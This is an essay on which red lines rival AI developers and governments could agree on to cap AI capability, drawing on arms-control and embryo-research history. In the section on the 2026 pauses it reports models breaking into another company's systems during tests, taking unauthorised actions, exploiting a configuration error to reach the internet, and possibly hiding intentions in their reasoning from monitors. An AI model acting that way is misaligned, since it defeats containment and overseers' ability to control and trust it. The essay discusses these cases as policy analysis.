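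Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026) that the rule restricted scientists very little when they accepted it, and that they began asking for an extension once going further seemed feasible. She suggests the rule may only ever have been a symbol of what the public would tolerate. Chan replies to such worries that moving a limit after public debate does not prove the slope is slippery, and that some rules should change as knowledge and moral views do.

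The timing does support Smajdor, but scientists haven't used salami tactics. They have argued openly for a new limit, and the 2016 teams didn't go on to day 15 and wait for complaints. The law hasn't changed in the decade since the technology reached the limit. Scientists may have been patient partly because breaking the rule is a crime in Britain, and partly because growing an embryo for longer gives one laboratory no power over another.

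Researchers can now make structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, which has opened a way around the 14-day rule. These "embryo models" do not start with fertilisation, so there is no first day to count from. The society's 2021 guidelines exempt them from the rule, and Britain's regulations do not cover them either. According to a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, Australia's decision to regulate them as embryos has effectively stopped the research there. A cap on AI that relied on one familiar measure could fail in the same way if developers found a different kind of system that the measure did not fit.

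### Which weapons are offensive?

About sixty states sent delegates to the World Disarmament Conference, which opened at Geneva in February 1932. Agreeing on numbers of soldiers and guns would have meant arguing over every country's share, so Britain and others proposed banning whole types of weapon. In April the conference accepted this in principle and asked its expert committees to identify the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians.

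The experts mostly classed other countries' weapons as offensive. Britain and the United States, which had the largest battle fleets, considered battleships defensive and wanted to abolish submarines. France and Japan considered submarines defensive because they offered protection against stronger fleets. Japan wanted to abolish aircraft carriers, which could bring an American air force across the Pacific.

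The draft treaty that Britain presented in March 1933 would have limited tanks to 16 tons, about the weight of its own newest medium tank. It would also have banned aerial bombing except for "police purposes" in outlying regions, which was how Britain controlled parts of its empire. Winston Churchill had satirized such self-serving proposals in a 1928 speech about a disarmament conference of zoo animals. The rhinoceros wanted to ban teeth but keep horns, which it called mainly defensive, and the bear wanted to allow only hugging.

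Few weapons are purely offensive or purely defensive, although the words suggest two distinct kinds. A heavy gun can protect a border or prepare an invasion, and a defending army needs tanks to retake lost ground. Governments could all accept the distinction in principle because each supplied its own definition. A developer can likewise supply its own definition of "no AI beyond human level" by choosing which people to compare the AI with, which tasks to use and how to run the tests.

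Germany did suggest a clear definition. The Treaty of Versailles had already banned it from having tanks, submarines, military aircraft and most heavy artillery, so it argued that the victors had settled in 1919 which weapons were offensive. The list was precise and every delegation knew of it, so it was probably the most conspicuous option in Schelling's terms. But France would not give up its advantage over Germany without stronger security guarantees.

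Better definitions might not have saved the conference, since Germany wanted equal rights and France wanted protection from Germany. Hitler withdrew Germany in October 1933, and the talks faded out the following year. But the effort to identify which weapons were offensive used up months and gave governments technical grounds for opposing proposals they disliked.

### Tons and inches

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that rivals can keep to limits that are matters of degree, at least for a while. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the negotiations by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building battleships at once and scrap 66 that they had finished or begun. The final treaty, which France and Italy also signed, limited the size of each ship and each fleet.

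| Type of ship | Maximum weight of each | Largest gun | Total for each navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 for France and Italy |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, with some exceptions | 8 inches | 135,000 tons for Britain and the United States, 81,000 for Japan, 60,000 for France and Italy |
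| Cruisers and other warships | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | no limit |

Some of these numbers came from ships that already existed, and none marked a break in what a ship could do. Sixteen inches was about the size of the largest guns on the battleships of the day, and Britain had recently built cruisers just under 10,000 tons. Navies weighed their ships in different ways, so the negotiators also had to agree on a common measure, "standard displacement", which was the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel or reserve boiler water.

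The limits on battleships worked. Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped ships they had already paid for, and none of them started a new battleship from 1923 to 1936. Schelling doubted that enemies could keep to a maximum bomb size if they had to find the limit without negotiating, but these governments had talked for three months and written down the details. They could also count each other's battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide.

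Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty did not limit their number. Soon all five navies were building them at or near the treaty's maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. In 1930 another treaty limited cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches, and Japan responded with a class that carried fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches. The United States answered with cruisers that carried fifteen 6-inch guns. Japan also designed a small aircraft carrier to weigh less than 10,000 tons, because the Washington treaty did not count carriers below that weight.

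The battleship limits encouraged navies to develop the carrier, which later made the battleship obsolete. The United States and Japan each built large carriers from unfinished hulls that they would otherwise have had to scrap. Companies under an AI cap would have similar reasons to invest in whatever the cap left out, which might matter more than what it covered.

Navies also broke the weight limit a little at a time. Nobody could tell a cruiser's weight by looking at it, and the treaty had no inspectors. Several cruisers exceeded the limit by more than a tenth, sometimes because designers had kept adding equipment. Britain got a close look at one only by accident, when the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936, months before the treaty expired. Dockyard staff found that it was well over 10,000 tons.

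The inequality between the navies ended the treaty. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American battleship tonnage and accepted 60, in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60. Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. In 1934 Japan demanded the same ceiling for everyone, as those behind in AI might demand a common cap, and the United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Without the 35,000-ton limit on battleships, Japan had no reason to stay near that size, and less than a year later it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

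### How the cases differ from a cap on AI

| Test | Nuclear non-use | 14-day rule | Ban on offensive weapons | Washington treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different in kind | Yes, by mechanism | Partly, because of the primitive streak | In name only | No |
| Unique | Yes | Only after committees chose it | No | No |
| Recognised by both sides | Yes | Yes for embryos, not for embryo models | No | Yes |
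| Visible when crossed | Yes | Mainly to inspectors, or if researchers publish | Never tested | Yes for new battleships, no for extra weight |
| Acceptable to both | Mostly | Yes until 2016, disputed since | No | Yes until Japan rejected its share |
| How long it lasted | Since 1945 | In British law since 1990 | Never agreed | 1922 to 1936 |

The two lines that lasted longest did not both mark an obvious break, and the naval limits marked none. The three lines that held for any length of time had a meaning that both sides recognised, while the ban on offensive weapons, which never took effect, did not. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but a shared definition seems more necessary than a natural break.

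The norm against using nuclear weapons also has an advantage that a cap on AI would lack, because it lets states keep the weapons. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union observed it while building tens of thousands of warheads. Each could hold back without trusting the other, since it could respond in kind if struck first. The same was true of gas in the Second World War, and it would be true of a rule that people must approve major military decisions by AI.

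A cap on capability forbids even possessing a system above it, so a side that obeyed the cap could not answer a breach with an equally capable system. Navies under the Washington Naval Treaty were in a similar position, but a battleship took three years or more to build, so a navy that saw a rival start one had time to respond. An AI developer that ignored a cap could be far ahead within months.

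Some breaches are also easier to notice than others. A nuclear attack would be a single event that nobody could mistake for a slightly larger version of something permitted. A breach of an AI limit would be more like an overweight cruiser, because a developer could go 10 per cent over a cap on time horizons without METR's tests reliably showing it. An embryo researcher who went past day 14 would have to publish the results to get credit for them, whereas an AI company could use a forbidden model privately for its own research.

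The cases also differ in when the line began to constrain people. The Washington treaty did so from the first day, and governments signed it because none of them wanted to pay for a building race. The embryo rule, by contrast, prohibited nothing scientists were able to do for a generation. That made it easy to adopt, and by the time it began to bind, it was the default, so scientists who wanted to change it had to argue for the change publicly. But because nobody could break the rule during that generation, its survival then is poor evidence that people will keep a rule once they can break it.

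People who signed the Statement on Superintelligence supported a ban without giving up any existing system, and some may feel differently when a ban would take one away from them. AI developers are also unlikely to have a generation to get used to a limit. Britain took six years to turn the Warnock committee's recommendation into law. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months for six years, they would double twenty times, from 27 hours to about 14,000 working years. Progress may well slow down before then, but AI would probably reach a limit set anywhere near human level while legislators were still discussing it.

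## Would another line attract agreement more easily?

Rivals who find human-level capability too vague a limit might agree on a different one. They could stop at current capabilities, cap the computing power used in training, ban AI research done without people, or give up training methods that take AI beyond the human examples it learns from.

The table scores these limits on the five tests drawn from Schelling's argument. The scores are judgements, since nobody seems to have tried Schelling's prize exercise on limits for AI. In that exercise, people would separately write down a limit and win a prize if their answers matched.

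| Test | Human level | Stop now | Compute limit | No fully automated AI research | Training only by imitating people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different in kind | No | Yes | No | Only when nobody is left in the work | Nearly |
| Unique | No | Yes, once there is a date | Only if a treaty picks the number | Mostly | No |
| Recognised by both sides | No | Mostly | Yes, once written down | Partly | By engineers |
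| Visible when crossed | Late and uncertainly | For large training runs | For large training runs | Poorly | Hardly at all |
| Acceptable to both | Depends where it falls | Not at present | Depends on the number | Perhaps | No |

### Stopping now

"No further" resembles "no gas" because neither leaves any question about how much is allowed. Rivals wouldn't have to define human level or compare AI with people.

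Armies often stop fighting where they are. At the Korean armistice talks, China and North Korea first asked for the thirty-eighth parallel, but in November 1951 both sides accepted the existing front line, provided they signed an armistice within thirty days. They missed the deadline and fought over hills for another year and a half. Two weeks before the armistice of July 1953, Chinese forces were still attacking to gain ground. The status quo is conspicuous, but it keeps changing, so rivals also need to agree on a date. Announcing that date in advance gives them a reason to rush. An AI company that expected a freeze on 1 January would try to finish its biggest training run in December.

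An agreement would also have to specify which activities must stop. If developers could no longer train new models but could still improve the software around existing ones, AI would keep getting more capable for a while.

Dickens argues that a pause would be harder to achieve once AI reaches human level than it is now. AI that could do most jobs would be worth so much that developers would want to keep going, and their lobbyists would fight any pause. A pause would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors would struggle to find AI research if one person in a garage with a good model could do what now takes a team of PhDs.

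Dickens also doubts some people's plan for a cautious developer to stay ahead as long as possible and then use its whole lead for safety work at the last minute, when AI can help most. At that point, the developer would have to choose between a certain loss (its profits, and perhaps the race) and a disaster that might never happen. Dickens thinks the pressure to continue would distort the developer's judgement of the risk.

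The main counterargument, which Dickens raises himself, is that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it takes people's jobs. That anger might create enough political will to outweigh the profits. He hopes it does, but sees no reason to wait for it. Even if he is right about the anger, it may not help a limit at human level, because angry voters will probably demand that companies stop immediately, whatever level AI has reached.

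Stopping now is probably the easiest limit to recognise, but neither the leading companies nor their governments are asking for it. Stopping is already expensive, since roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI by the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A freeze would also preserve the leader's advantage, so a follower would want something in return.

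### A limit on computing power

A compute limit caps the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Because it limits an input, inspectors can check it before the model exists, without measuring what the model can do.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's governance team draft a treaty around such a limit. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

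Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would take about a week to reach the monitored level and about two years to reach the prohibited one, so a small hidden cluster could break the rules only slowly.

The limit is practical to check because a leading model needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a few suppliers. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices to build into them.

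But nothing special happens at 10²⁴ operations, so a developer can always ask why the limit is set there. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. They suggest a low figure because a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. Two well-known models already exceed it. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

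Limiting the choice to powers of ten still leaves several candidates. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 used 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI used 10²⁶. Those laws impose duties on developers and don't ban any models, but a negotiator who wanted a looser limit than MIRI's could cite either.

An official number can become focal even when it is arbitrary. Knittel and Stango's *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (2003) studied American credit cards in the 1980s, when many states set a maximum interest rate. In the working paper that preceded it, they reported that well over half of the card issuers in their sample charged exactly the maximum.

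That could mean that lenders wanted to charge more and the law stopped them. Knittel and Stango built a statistical model to separate this from collusion, and found that many lenders charged the maximum even though competition would have led them to charge less. Suppose competition would push rates down to 15 per cent and the ceiling is 18. The lenders all earn more if they all charge 18, but each could win customers by charging 17. They need a rate that each expects the others to charge, and the legal ceiling, which was meant to protect borrowers, gave them one.

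This is encouraging for a compute limit, because the lenders were tempted to cheat and had no natural break to guide them. But they could see each other's rates, whereas AI companies can't see each other's training runs. The collusion also became harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the market went national and lenders faced more competitors, many of them presumably used to a different ceiling. AI companies already compete worldwide, under laws that set different thresholds.

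Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit on computing power. Suppose they cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. To keep capability from rising, rivals would have to lower the limit every year and argue about the number again each time.

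To deal with this, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This limit is much less clear-cut than a count of operations. It applies to ideas, which researchers can develop on a whiteboard, and officials would have to decide which ideas are dangerous.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead under the draft. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing to restrain others, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore depends on both countries valuing safety more than their positions in the race, as a common cap at human level would.

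### No AI research without people

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, dismiss "AGI" as too vacuous a threshold to shape what a rival expects. They would put a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that is fully autonomous rather than AI-assisted. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, draws the same line. Hendrycks and Khoja write that sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI by themselves.

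A limit on automated AI research addresses rivals' fears more directly than a limit at human-level capability. If AI research ran by itself, its owner might get so far ahead that others could never catch up, or might lose control of the result. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a country's allies would have reason to worry about a loss of control. Both a leader and a follower could therefore want this limit, although a leader that expects to stay in control has less reason to.

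A limit on the use of AI in AI research could be drawn at two simple points. The first is a ban on any use, but developers have been using AI in their research for a long time. Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. The second is a ban on research with no people involved, but a developer could comply by paying someone to approve each experiment, even if people did only a hundredth of the work and research had sped up enormously.

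Negotiators could require "meaningful" human approval, but they would have to say how much approval is meaningful, as they would for human control of military decisions.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. Laws also rely on imprecise words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that rivals start with an ambiguous line and clarify it by talking or, if necessary, through early, limited sabotage.

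The power grid is weak evidence, because states have other reasons not to attack it. Courts also keep the word "reasonable" usable by deciding one case after another, and the losing side has to accept each ruling. Talks between governments could partly serve the same purpose, but only if each government learned enough about the other's research to have cases to discuss.

### What the developers themselves fear

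People who build AI seem to worry more readily about automated research than about human-level AI. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

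The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement. Andrew Trask's count, which thezvi relays in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, suggests that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and Google DeepMind. These small shares include many of the most senior researchers.

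The statement did not call for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party verifying the slowdown.

They also disagreed about what the tools should be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of their comments. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam said he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to responding in a panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, valued the statement mainly because it builds shared awareness that companies need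 to coordinate.

Schulman's reason is close to Schelling's idea of common knowledge. Many researchers may have worried privately about automated research, but a public list lets each of them see that the others worry too, and that their employers know it. But the list doesn't set a stopping point, because "pacing" refers to speed, which is a matter of degree, and the statement gives no figure. The researcher Nate Soares complained that the statement's phrase "emerging risks" could mean either models that break into other companies' computers or machines that replace humanity. thezvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate, and right, because it let people with different fears sign.

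State legislators soon asked for something more formal. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. It too left the companies to agree on the pace.

### What could rivals copy from the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training that year without any agreement between them. If their pauses had been clearly defined, other companies could have matched them, and a shared limit might have emerged without negotiation.

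| Pause | What came before it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and its coming model Astra showed signs of critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold |
| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
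| OpenAI, autumn | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |

OpenAI gave the details of the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, when the two weeks were over. A rival that wanted to match the pause would have learned which training had stopped and for how long. It would not have learned exactly what would let the largest run go ahead, only that OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. Another company can't easily apply that standard to its own models or tell whether OpenAI has met it.

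Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, compares the two cases). Because both companies announced their pauses late, neither could have used the other's as a signal to stop at the same time.

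OpenAI's second pause followed the same pattern. The company described its new containment in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and the Jakarta Post published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) a day later, on 24 October. According to the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, training had resumed more than three weeks earlier.

Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner sees the lack of a fixed length as part of the idea of pacing, which she says means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, Axios reports. That is sensible for a company's own engineers, who can tell what work remains, but a rival can tell less easily. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

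Each company paused because its AI had gone somewhere or done something outside the bounds of a test. The companies hadn't agreed on this trigger, so it is perhaps the closest the year came to tacit bargaining. It is also easier to recognise than a level of ability, because a model either entered a system without permission or it didn't. Outsiders can sometimes see it too. Hugging Face had detected the break-in and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it with its own test.

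Rivals could argue over definitions even here. Axios notes that Anthropic's models had not technically "escaped" during testing, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. A bigger drawback is that the trigger isn't tied to human-level capability. An AI far more capable than people would never set it off if it behaved well or hid what it had done. And the pause ends once engineers fix the containment failure, so the trigger slows development without limiting how capable AI eventually becomes.

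An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would use tests for dangerous capabilities as the shared trigger instead. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Companies would still have to agree on which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous.

A company can also withdraw a trigger that it announced alone. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause and said it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* argues that "will not" would be more accurate. Either way, Anthropic's rivals can no longer rely on it to stop first.

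The companies are converging faster on safeguards than on limits. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes OpenAI's new rule that staff must stop a run if they can't dismiss an alarm as false within 30 minutes. Anthropic has built a similar system that automatically blocks apparent escape attempts. Another company could copy either approach without learning a rival's secrets, but the monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

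### Limits on method

Developers could also agree to give up a method of building AI, however capable the resulting systems would be. The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scored attempts. Without it, they would learn only by imitating people. Of the possible limits on AI, this one is the most like the line against nuclear weapons, which also depends on how the weapon works. OpenAI already used this distinction when it paused reinforcement learning in the summer.

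The boundary between imitation and reinforcement learning is blurry. Suppose a developer has a model attempt a million mathematics problems, keeps the attempts that a computer marks as correct, and trains the next model to imitate them. The training uses only imitation, but the effect is much like reinforcement learning. Developers could agree to imitate only human work, but they would have to prove that humans wrote their training data, which is hard when a great deal of new text comes from AI.

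A breach would be very hard to detect from outside because both kinds of training use the same chips in the same buildings. In reinforcement learning, a model also produces huge numbers of answers, as it does for paying customers. Scher and colleagues would begin by checking whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors enforcing a limit on method would have to examine the training data and code, which companies guard more closely than almost anything else.

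Developers would probably refuse the limit anyway, because they have used reinforcement learning in nearly all their leading models. They also use it to make models safer. OpenAI, for example, rewards its models during this training for being honest about their actions and limitations. Under a ban, developers would lose some of these safety gains, and models could still surpass human level even if they were trained only by imitation.

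A milder rule would require models to reason in text that people can read. OpenAI's monitoring already relies partly on such text. But Fortune points to research, some of it from Anthropic, that found the text doesn't always reflect a model's real motivations. OpenAI says it designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. An inspector could easily confirm that a model writes out its reasoning, but could not as easily confirm that the text shows how the model actually reached its answer.

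### Can negotiators make a line bright?

None of these alternative lines is as clear as the one between nuclear and conventional weapons. People who want governments to draw red lines for AI disagree about how much this matters.

In September 2025 campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. Eleven Nobel laureates later endorsed it. The call did not specify the limits, but the organisers separately listed candidates, such as a ban on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation.

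Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, objected that hardly any of the candidates was a red line in the usual sense of an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action. Models keep getting better at tests of self-replication, for instance, with no obvious point at which to stop them. The UN secretary-general had told the Security Council that AI should never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka thought AI had already crossed this line, since it gives would-be makers of biological weapons a little help. He asked whether the secretary-general wanted to ban AI development at once. He also worried that people were endorsing very different things without realising it.

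Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety and helped to organise the call, replied that it left out specific lines on purpose. Even the core team could not agree on the wording, and he thought some versions would do more harm than good. He said the exact wording had to come from negotiation, and argued that governments should create a threshold if no natural one exists. He gave the example of aircraft and nuclear plant regulators, who accept a maximum chance of catastrophe that could just as well have had one more zero.

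Segerie is right that negotiators can make an arbitrary line work, as the committees behind the 14-day embryo rule did. But that line became focal only after they had chosen it. Until governments choose a line, each can assume that the others have the same one in mind, and they can't find out from a long list of signatures. Habryka's complaint therefore applies more strongly to the call as a limit in itself than to the call as a way to start negotiations. A few weeks before the call's deadline, governments have not agreed on a line.

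### Human level as the purpose, compute as the limit

Rivals may be able to combine a limit that people understand with one that inspectors can check. They could declare that their agreement is meant to prevent AI beyond human level, and enforce it by limiting computing power, with the limit set low enough to leave a margin. Scher and colleagues' draft takes this approach, with the aim of preventing superintelligence and a limit measured in computing operations. British law on embryo research similarly counts days, so nobody has to find the primitive streak to know when an experiment must end.

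The goal of keeping AI below human level gives negotiators a way to justify a specific compute limit. Suppose they estimate that training an AI beyond human level would take 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, but could be wrong by a factor of ten. They plan to review the limit every two years, and expect better methods to make each operation nine times as effective by then. The limit should then be about 10²⁶ / (10 × 9), or roughly 10²⁴ operations. These inputs are invented, and negotiators would dispute all of them, but evidence could change their estimates.

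A limit on operations would also make the disputed band around human level matter less, because inspectors would check only how many operations a developer had used. Rivals could still disagree about whether a given model was above or below human level, as long as they roughly agreed on what they wanted to prevent.

That rough agreement might still be missing. Someone who thinks AI has already passed human level would start from a much lower figure than 10²⁶, while someone who thinks it remains far off would start from a higher one. Developers could also use the limit's purpose to argue against it. A developer whose planned run needs 10²⁵ operations could say that the result would be harmless and well below human level, so there is no reason to forbid it. The developer might be correct, because a margin is bound to rule out many harmless models.

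Declarations could make the combined limit easier to recognise. A figure such as 10²⁴ operations means the same in English and Chinese, while the terms "SI" and "AI" evidently do not. If both governments published the figure and its purpose on the same day, with an agreed way of counting operations, they and companies would know what each government had committed to.

Rivals could then use capability tests to tell whether the limit was too loose. They might agree that if any model trained within the limit passed a certain score, the limit would fall by a factor of ten. A developer would have a reason to hide a high score, but its rivals could train models of the same size and find out what the permitted computing power can now do. They would miss only the gains from the developer's secret methods.

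Companies and governments would have to set a precedent by visibly stopping when they could have continued. The pauses of 2026 did little to set one because the companies revealed their terms so late. Before its next large run, a company could publish what event would make it stop, what training it would stop, and the conditions for starting again. If the event happened and a competitor then stopped the same kind of training on the same terms, each would have some evidence that the other understood the limit the same way.
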